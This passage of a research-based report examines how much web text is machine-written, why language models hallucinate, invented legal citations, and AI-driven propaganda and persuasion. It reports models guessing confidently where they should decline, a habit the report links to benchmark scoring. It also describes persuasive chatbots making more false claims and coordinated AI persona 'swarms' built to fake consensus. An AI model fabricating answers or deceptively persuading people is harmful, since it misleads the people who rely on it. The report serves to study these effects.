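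Detectors disagree most about texts that people wrote together with a language model. When Visokay and colleagues tested their detectors on 258 such essays and scientific texts, Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%. One survey may therefore count a page whose author asked a model to fix the grammar, while another may not. Most of the estimates also group that page with one that a model expanded from a single sentence, although only the expanded page is likely to contain many claims that its author never made.

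### Correcting for detector errors

The share of texts that a detector flags differs from the prevalence, because the detector flags some human texts and misses some machine texts. The size of the difference depends on its sensitivity and its specificity. Specificity is the share of human-written texts that the detector correctly leaves alone, or one minus the false positive rate. The flag rate is then:

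flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity flags 10% of a collection, the share that is machine-written is (0.10 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.86, or about 7%. In a collection of 1,000 pages, about 70 are machine-written. The detector catches 63 of them and wrongly flags 37 of the 930 human-written pages, for a total of 100 flagged pages.

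When machine text is rare, the estimate of how much text is machine-written depends much more on the detector's specificity than on its sensitivity. If sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only to 8%. But a specificity of 99% would give an estimate of 10%, and a specificity of 92% would give 2.4%.

The newspaper figure of 9.1% depends on how often Pangram mistakes human text for machine text. Russell and colleagues cite an outside test in which it wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts. At that rate, fewer than 150 of their roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be mistakes. But Graphite found that Pangram flagged 1.8% of web articles from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which must be human-written. Correcting for Graphite's error rates lowers the newspaper figure to about 7.5%. The two studies used different versions of Pangram and different kinds of articles, so the true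 figure could lie anywhere between 7.5% and 9.1%.

Of the five teams, only Visokay and colleagues corrected for both kinds of error. They measured false positives by running their detectors on 30 web snapshots from before 2022 and treating almost every flag as a mistake. They had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human texts in a standard test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. To check that people had written the old pages, they ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of them. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

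Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a list of web pages that are certainly machine-written, so the team relied on test collections. Open Pangram caught only 36% of the non-English machine text in the one collection that covered other languages. The team then fitted a statistical model that uses the same principle as the Rogan-Gladen correction but allows error rates to differ between kinds of page, and weighted each kind by its share of Common Crawl.

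The published margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. A rise in flags after 2022 could mean more machine text or more false alarms, and the data alone cannot separate the two. The researchers assumed that the detectors' error rates changed only once, after 2021. Fifteen versions of the model with that assumption gave results between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no change gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, the researchers let the false-alarm rate vary freely over time, and the result fell to between 9% and 22%.

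### Why Pew found 10% and Visokay 24%

The gap between these two studies is larger than it first appears, because Bestvater and colleagues sampled only English pages. For pages solely in English, Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure. They used the same archive and the same main detector one month later.

Detector errors probably shift Pew Research Center's 10% estimate by only a few percentage points. Pew did not correct for these errors, but its detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests a specificity of about 99%. In a large English test by Visokay and colleagues, the same detector, Open Pangram, had a sensitivity of 72%. With those two numbers, the Rogan-Gladen correction raises Pew's estimate to about 13%. This is only a rough check, because the two teams set the detector to different thresholds.

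The choice of pages explains much more. Visokay and colleagues discarded the 42% of page captures that had fewer than 500 characters of main text or that their software could not read, while Pew set no such minimum. If none of the discarded pages contained machine text, and if English pages were discarded at the same rate as the rest, the prevalence among all English pages would be about 19% instead of 32.8%.

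The two teams also gave the detector different text from each page. Visokay's team removed menus, footers and similar material first. Pew used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which leave out code and images but keep the menus. A generated article surrounded by human-written menus may score lower than it would alone.

Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they kept every page and skipped this cleaning. Pew's 10% is below that range, although they write that the range "brackets" it. Different thresholds may explain the rest of the gap. Pew chose a threshold of 0.2 because it made Open Pangram's results match those of Pangram's commercial detector. Visokay's setting seems to flag pages more readily, since it flagged 4.5% of old English pages and Pew's flagged about 1%. Neither team tested this explanation.

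The two results therefore measure different things. Pew's 10% is the share of all English pages, including nearly empty ones, that a cautious detector flags. Visokay's 32.8% is an estimate for English pages with at least a paragraph of text.

### Where machine text is most common

Visokay and colleagues divided websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. Machine text appears on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard. The share rises to 27.5% of pages in the bottom tier, which holds 90% of all domains, including those of a German hair salon and a Swedish rabbit breeder. The two lowest tiers account for 79% of the increase in machine text since December 2021, somewhat more than their 70.5% share of pages.

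Machine text is much more common on commercial sites than on official ones. Its prevalence is 29.5% on .com pages, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. Bestvater and colleagues found lower figures in a similar order for early 2026: about 9% on .com, 5% on .org and 1% on both .edu and .gov. This is partly because .com sites have more pages in English, but Visokay and colleagues found that most of the difference remains after they adjust for language, length and tier.

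Studies disagree on whether machine text is more common in English or in other languages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17.0% of pages without any English contain machine text, about half the share for English pages. The figure is uncertain because it relies on a single detector that performs poorly outside English, and other versions of their model put it between 13% and 18%. Russell and colleagues found the opposite pattern in American newspapers, with AI use in 8.0% of English articles and 31.0% of articles in other languages, mostly Spanish. Machine translation seemed a likely cause, so they translated 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran the detector again. Translation usually lowered the scores, which suggests that it is not the main cause.

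The rate also varies widely by newspaper and type of article. Russell and colleagues flagged 1.7% of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest rate, 27.7%, and stories about war and conflict had one of the lowest, 4.3%. Two newspaper owners, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15%, while Hearst's was below 1%. At *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text (4.5% against 0.7%), and prominent guest writers wrote many of the flagged pieces.

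### How much of it people see

None of these estimates accounts for how often people read each page. A page that nobody opens counts as much as a newspaper's front page, and machine text is most common on the sites with the fewest links.

Visokay and colleagues describe a second way of weighting pages, by how often someone following links at random would land on them, but they give no overall result for it. Their figures for each tier imply a result between 16% and 21%. Real readers do not click at random, so this is only a rough sign that exposure is lower than 23.6%.

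Search results are a better guide. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms, collected in June 2025. Graphite classified 14% of the articles in those results as mostly machine-written, but only 7% of those ranked first. Its detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written text and missed 0.6% of machine-written text. If those error rates hold for search results, adjusting for them with the Rogan-Gladen correction lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%.

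Graphite concludes that machine-written articles do badly in search. Its comparison exaggerates this, because search results include articles from before ChatGPT, while the 50% figure covers only new articles. Graphite also compared pairs of articles that appeared for the same search term and found that the human-written one tended to rank higher. But it picked the pairs at random without matching them by age, and older articles have had longer to attract links.

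Machine text was easier to come across on Bing. Researchers He and Govindan searched for 10,000 titles of how-to articles between February and August 2025. Of the sites they could classify in the results, 13.6% were mostly machine text. About two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the first 20 results. Both figures are probably too low, because the free detector they used misses text from the newest language models.

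Chatbots that search the web also pass on machine-written text. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram flagged about 16% of the cited sources as machine-written, with the highest share for questions about the environment. Graphite found a similar share, 18%, among articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. Someone who reads only the chatbot's answer may still take in a claim from one of these pages.

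Chatbot answers are also machine-generated text, but surveys of web pages don't count them. According to Bestvater and colleagues, about half of American adults use chatbots, and 24% use them every day. These people may well get more machine-generated text from chatbots than from all the websites they visit.

The surveys also provide very little evidence about social media. Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind a login, content inside apps, or sites that block its software. Visokay and colleagues note that this excludes many of the major platforms. Most posts and comments would be too short to classify reliably anyway. Howard's 2019 warning was about Twitter and email as well as the web, and Zelikman's was about Reddit. The web now has a great deal of machine text, but these figures cannot show whether the same is true of places where people mostly talk to each other.

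## Why fluent machine text can be false, and whether the web has become less accurate

Language models still present falsehoods as fact, rarely on everyday questions and often on obscure ones. Nobody yet knows whether this has made the web as a whole less accurate. Dolezal and colleagues tested this directly and found no sign of a decline, but their test was too small to detect anything except a very large one.

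### How false statements arise

A language model learns which text is likely, and likely text is often correct. Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough English rarely misspells a word. But a person's birthday can't be inferred from their name or career, so a model can reliably give the right date only if the date was in its training text, preferably many times.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

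The team, three of whose four members work at OpenAI, proved that models will make such errors even if their training text contains no falsehoods. The proof compares writing true statements with sorting statements into true and false, where half the pile is true and the other half consists of randomly chosen false ones. Any language model can do the sorting, by counting a statement as true when the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that mostly writes true statements must give them high probabilities, so it will also sort well. It follows that a model that sorts badly will also write falsehoods:

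error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could produce. For birthdays V/E is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and it is usually small after the first stage of training, which brings the two closer. So a model that misclassifies 40% of the birthday statements in the sorting task will get roughly 80% or more wrong when it writes them.

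A method from Alan Turing can estimate the share of facts that a model has had no chance to learn. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list. About one in five of the next sightings will probably be a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model can learn Einstein's birthday because many texts mention it, but it is liable to make mistakes about the birthday of someone known only from an obituary.

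Other errors occur because models repeat false statements from their training text or process words in chunks. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, probably in part because such models read the word in pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. Working step by step can fix that kind of mistake, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

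### Why guessing pays

A model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The first stage of training rules this out, because such a model would be useless at predicting text. Companies then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions, and at that stage they could teach it to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because of how tests are scored. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

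Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The cautious model declines to answer the remaining 40, while the other guesses at all of them and gets 10 right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with 1 point off per error | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |

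If wrong answers carry no penalty, the guessing model scores ten points higher, even though 30 of its answers are false. A developer who wants to top the rankings therefore has a reason to prefer it.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence level, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p exceeds t. The penalty is one point at t = 50% and three at t = 75% (the paper misprints this as two). Under the usual scoring, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than a blank answer earns. With a one-point penalty, the guess loses almost a full point on average.

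The first part of this account is a theorem about models after their first stage of training. The second is an argument about incentives, and the team did not test whether different scoring would produce more cautious models. Other pressures probably matter too. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training that rewards confident, detailed answers encourages fabrication, and models overrate their own accuracy most on rare subjects.

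OpenAI's own results fit the argument. The October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. That month's version of GPT-5 answered 44% correctly and 52% incorrectly, so it declined only about 4%. The August version did slightly better, with 46% right and 49% wrong.

### How often current models err

Error rates from 2022, such as Marcus's count for Galactica, are out of date. More recent figures range from under 1% to about 50%, depending on how hard the questions are, whether the model can search the web, and whether the testers count single claims or whole answers.

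**Hard questions, without search.** Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* contains 6,000 questions from six professional and academic fields. Its main index runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

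By the spring of 2026, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had measured was 57%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, declines 40 and gets 10 wrong, its hallucination rate is 20%, although only 10% of its responses are false. Developers have since released newer models, which may well do better.

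In December 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and used another model with web access to grade the answers. Aigazine reports that 0.8% of the claims were incorrect and 5.8% of the responses contained at least one major error. GPT-5.1 had done worse on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.

An error rate of 0.8% per claim is low, but long texts contain many claims. If errors were independent, an article with 50 claims would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one error. This is a rough guide to what someone might publish without checking, since an article on an obscure subject would probably contain more errors than an ordinary conversation.

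OpenAI reported further gains in 2026. According to Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether false claims fell from 10% to about 5%, for example, or from 1% to about 0.5%.

**Answers that use search.** A model that can search can look up an obituary that wasn't in its training data. Search reduces hallucinations but does not end them, because a search can fail, and the usual scoring still rewards a guess when it does. The model can also misread a source or rely on a bad one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools with built-in search still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the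 time.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a large test of AI assistants in which journalists judged answers to questions about the news. According to Voronoi, a data site, the assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases. That figure includes every answer with at least one significant problem, most often poor sourcing. About 20% of answers had major accuracy problems. Even that is far above OpenAI's 5.8%, but having journalists check answers about current events is a harder test than having a model grade ordinary conversations.

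Two later audits were more favourable. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff graded the answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. The most common failures were giving out-of-date figures as current and treating rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. A reader would struggle to spot either, because the statement was true at some other time or place.

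The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how chatbots handle foreign propaganda. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how they wrote 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. Two products built on language models can therefore differ a lot in accuracy, and people may see the less accurate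 one without asking for it.

### Invented citations

Invented citations are among the easiest hallucinations to count, because a court case either exists or it doesn't, and a lawyer's opponent has a good reason to look it up. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated content. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such content. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he makes a few exceptions at his discretion.

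The list had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,398 in early May 2026 and, according to the legal technology company Vaquill, 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States. It has grown by about five entries a day since December. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

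People without a lawyer accounted for 28 of the 50 most recent decisions in early May 2026, and lawyers for 18. The rest included people who decide cases. The Superior Court of Québec annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on four invented cases and one invented scholarly work. Georgia's supreme court threw out a trial court's order in a case where both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on false citations. Courts usually respond with a warning or a modest fine, but UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a judge who ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's costs.

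Some of these users had paid for specialist software. Charlotin lists a LexisNexis product or the legal assistant CoCounsel as the tool involved in three of the 50 decisions. This fits the error rates Magesh and colleagues found.

More people use models for legal work and judges now know what to look for, so the growth in cases doesn't mean that models are getting worse. But Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* finds no consistent fall in legal hallucination rates from one GPT model to the next. It also shows why checking citations takes time. Some lead nowhere, while others lead to a real case with a different name, so finding a case at the cited page is not enough.

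The database can't show what share of filings contain invented citations, because it includes only those that someone noticed. Princeton CITP notes that 633,000 civil cases were pending in American federal courts in 2025, while UIC Law Library counts just over 220 federal cases of AI hallucination in the first quarter of 2026. Judges have caught the problem in a tiny fraction of cases, though invented citations are more likely to be caught in court than on an ordinary website, where nobody is paid to check the references.

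Invented references have also reached scientific papers, as Michael Black warned when Galactica appeared. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells detectors, reported on 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Its staff checked the references that its software could not match to any real publication, and confirmed 100 invented citations in 51 papers, or about 1% of the total. These papers had passed expert review, so the reviewers had evidently not looked up every reference. An invented reference means that the authors didn't read the work they cited, though it doesn't make the paper's results wrong.

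### The web-wide test

People may correct or discard a model's false statements before they publish, so Dolezal and colleagues checked published pages. They used the monthly samples from their 35% estimate, which cover new websites from August 2022 to May 2025. If machine text makes the web less accurate, months with more of it should also have more false statements.

The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract up to five checkable claims, such as dates and statistics, from the first 6,000 characters of each page. They then recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and gave each person the claims from five pages. The participants searched for evidence in established sources and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or subject to conflicting evidence. The error rate for each month was the share of that month's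 claims that participants marked as refuted.

The error rate tended to be slightly lower in months with more AI text (correlation −0.19, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one). This result is not statistically significant, because a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up by chance 27% of the time if there were no real relationship (p = 0.27).

The result is also only weak evidence that machine text does no damage. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.34 in either direction to count as significant, and each month's error rate rests on very few pages. Fifty people checked five pages each, but about a fifth of those 250 checks were duplicates, used to measure how well the checkers agreed. That leaves around 200 different pages, or about six pages and at most 30 claims a month.

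Suppose that 5% of the claims on human-written pages are false, compared with 10% on machine-written pages. As machine text grew from almost nothing to 35% of new sites, the overall share of false claims would rise from 5% to 6.75%. But with a sample of 30 claims a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly figure by about four percentage points. The expected correlation would be only about 0.12, so a test of this size would usually miss a doubling of the error rate. It would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if roughly a third of the claims on machine-written pages were false. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that machine text on the web is mostly false, but it provides little evidence about smaller differences in accuracy.

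The team's definition of an error also favours machine text. If a page cites a study that doesn't exist, a checker will find nothing about it and will probably choose "not enough evidence", which does not count as an error. Inventing sources is a typical fault of language models, so the measure leaves out much of what worries critics. The checkers also worked fast, taking 41 minutes on average, which allows about 100 seconds per claim if every page supplied five.

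Comparing machine-written pages with human-written ones from the same month would have been a stronger test, because other changes to the web between 2022 and 2025 would not have affected the result. The team did this for other qualities and found, for example, that the AI pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. For accuracy, they reported only the correlation across months.

### What the public believes

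Dolezal and colleagues surveyed about 300 US adults, and most thought they were encountering incorrect information and hallucinations more often as AI content became more common. The paper reports that 75.1% leaned towards agreeing, 14.3% were neutral and 20.6% leaned towards disagreeing. These figures add up to 110%, so at least one is a misprint. If the mistake is in the first figure, the true share is probably about 65%, still a clear majority.

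The researchers present this as a gap between belief and evidence, but they asked people about their own experience and tested a sample of new websites that most people will never visit. Someone who gets wrong answers from a chatbot or reads false posts on social media could truthfully agree with the statement even if new websites were as accurate as ever. Personal impressions are also unreliable. People who have heard about hallucinations may notice errors they would once have overlooked, or blame AI for mistakes that a person made. Among respondents who took a side, people who rarely used AI were more likely than regular users to agree across the survey's six statements (88% to 76%). This could be because inexperience makes people more fearful, or because people who distrust AI avoid using it.

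### Compared with whose writing?

The error rate of machine text is meaningful only when compared with that of the writing it replaces. Machine text is most common on small commercial sites, where the alternative was often a hurried freelancer who rewrote other people's articles about mattresses or vitamins, and we shouldn't assume those articles were accurate. Critics tend to compare machine text with the work of careful experts, and by that standard an invented court case is inexcusable. A fair test would take pages on the same subjects from similar sites, some written by people and some by models, and have checkers who don't know which is which look up every claim and source.

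NPR and NewsGuard's test suggests that chatbots can be safer than search engines for questions about stories that propagandists have planted. The test covered 30 questions about false stories already in circulation. It does not show how chatbots and search engines compare on obscure facts, where models are weakest and a search might lead straight to the right page.

Many machine-written pages don't replace human-written ones, because nobody would have paid a person to write them. Even if their error rate matched that of human pages, they would still add to the number of false statements online. If the web doubles in size at a constant error rate, the numbers of false and true claims both double.

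## Whether cheap fluent text does harm

Cheap fluent text has clearly burdened people who have to check what others write, and it has filled part of the web with pages made to earn money from visitors. The evidence that it has misled whole populations is much weaker. Propagandists use language models, and chatbots can change people's opinions in experiments, but the large effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not appear.

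### Propaganda articles

Readers found GPT-2's news stories nearly as credible as real ones, but a credible story doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. In *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) also tested whether such stories changed readers' attitudes to immigration, using stories that GPT-2 had continued from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press. They didn't, whether or not the story suited the reader's politics. The original stories didn't either, so the result reflects how firmly Americans hold their views on immigration more than it reflects anything about GPT-2.

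The result was different for less familiar subjects. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

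| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from that prompt | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates how persuasive the model was, because the researchers picked the best article on each topic by how many respondents it had persuaded. A propagandist wouldn't know that in advance, and some of those articles probably scored highest by chance. The other rows show that GPT-3 was nearly as persuasive as the propagandists with hardly any human work. Respondents gave their opinions straight after reading, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasted. It also cannot show whether anyone would have opened these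 articles unprompted.

The same holds for short posts. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a test by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were also slightly worse at recognising false tweets written by GPT-3 (a score of 0.89, against 0.92 for those written by people). The difference is small, but in practice propagandists no longer need people to write their posts.

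### A propaganda site that adopted GPT-3

DC Weekly was a fake American news site that the BBC and researchers at Clemson University traced to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site's output before and after 20 September 2023, when its operators started using GPT-3. Until then the operators had copied stories, mostly from the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and swapped in their own site's name. Afterwards they had GPT-3 rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes with the articles, including a note that one article favoured Republicans and Trump.

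The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before the change, and covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets were persuasive, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as the number of staff, so the model may not account for all of the extra output.

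More articles do not necessarily mean more readers. The rewritten stories served mainly to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper when the operators planted stories of their own, which they did more than a dozen times. The most successful planted story claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Members of the US Congress and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it. Another thousand articles about crime would probably not have spread it much further.

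Quickly generated filler text does make a propaganda site easy to replace. Within months of the BBC's report, several similar sites appeared, posing as newspapers from other American cities.

### The case that the fears are overblown

*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that demand limits the spread of misinformation much more than supply does. Extra supply matters only if falsehoods were scarce before, or if people wanted more of them than they could find. Neither seems true. False stories were already free and plentiful, while good journalism is often behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little misinformation. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, and they seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan.

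They make a similar argument about quality. A better-written false story makes no difference to someone who never sees it, and most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. Language models can also improve reliable journalism. Because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable news for the harm to outweigh the benefit. Even when messages are tailored to each reader, the main expense is still reaching that reader.

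DC Weekly's history supports them on cost, since copying and pasting was already free. The 2024 elections also support them. Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don't Panic Yet* that traditional influences, including politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered far more than AI. They also collect evidence that mass persuasion fails even when it is heavily funded. One review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

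Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media. Conditions elsewhere may be worse. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses the examples of Mali and Ethiopia to argue that AI propaganda can threaten both weakly governed countries and countries where political actors are well equipped to organise online influence.

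One part of their argument has aged badly. In 2023 they saw no clear route by which the mistakes of well-meaning users could spread and seriously harm society, but invented court cases have since appeared in judges' own orders. The evidence about advertising also doesn't settle what happens when readers can converse with the program that produces the text.

### Chatbots that argue

A conversation persuades people more than an article does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with British adults about politics, in experiments with 76,977 participants. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the model moved them by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

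The most persuasive strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. But this strategy also made the models less accurate: 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were right when it was told to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

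In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then set models against people skilled at arguing, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for cash prizes, but the models still beat them by 4.6 points. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters, who had by then had extra coaching, disappeared.

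This is the best evidence that machine-generated text is dangerous because it is cheap to produce. Its volume persuades people, and they are poor at judging its content. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence that language models and people differ in persuasiveness overall. That is compatible with models having an advantage that depends on volume, because they cannot use it in a single message of fixed length.

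But the effect fades. When the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The participants were also paid volunteers, who talked for a median of 14 minutes. Both teams point out that few people would spend that long discussing tax policy with a stranger's chatbot.

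However, hundreds of millions of people choose to talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so whoever runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. A propagandist without one can still get a persuasive model cheaply, since extra training raised the effect of a small free model from about 6 points to 9. But they must then find people willing to talk to it.

### Coordinated personas

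Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, give the strongest answer to the argument about demand and reach. They accept that Russia's Internet Research Agency, the best-known troll operation of 2016, had little measurable success. One percent of Twitter users saw 70% of its posts, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. But that operation relied on people, who are slow and expensive and can't work around the clock.

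A swarm, as they define it, is a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities and memories over time, work towards a shared goal in different voices, adapt to the responses they get, need little supervision and can operate on several platforms. One person could run thousands of them. Such a swarm could do damage in several ways that do not depend on readers wanting misinformation:

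- **False consensus.** People adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think. Fifty neighbours who separately reach the same view are good evidence for it, but fifty accounts under one operator are worth no more than one.
- **Harassment.** Thousands of abusive messages to a journalist need only one reader to succeed.
- **Text for machines.** A pro-Russian group of sites called the Pravda network duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit. The likely audience is the software that collects training text for language models.

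In an older version of the first tactic, many accounts post an identical message. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that such campaigns exploit people's tendency to believe a claim more after hearing it repeatedly. As Zelikman warned in 2019, language models remove the identical wording that gives these campaigns away. Simon and Altay reply that repetition stops working when people distrust the source. A swarm's operator would therefore try to earn trust first, for instance by using an account to chat about gardening in a local group for a year before mentioning the election.

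Nobody has shown that this works outside the laboratory. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional, and in October 2026 *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still described the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched". The test by NPR and NewsGuard is also somewhat reassuring about text aimed at machines, because the chatbots mostly debunked the planted stories. But a successful swarm would look like ordinary users, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for a fake newspaper.

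Some propagandists may not care whether anyone believes them. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain point out that the Internet Research Agency wanted to entrench divisions more than to change minds, and that a propagandist can produce so much noise that citizens stop listening. An experiment that measures changes in opinion would miss both harms.

### Sites that exist to earn money

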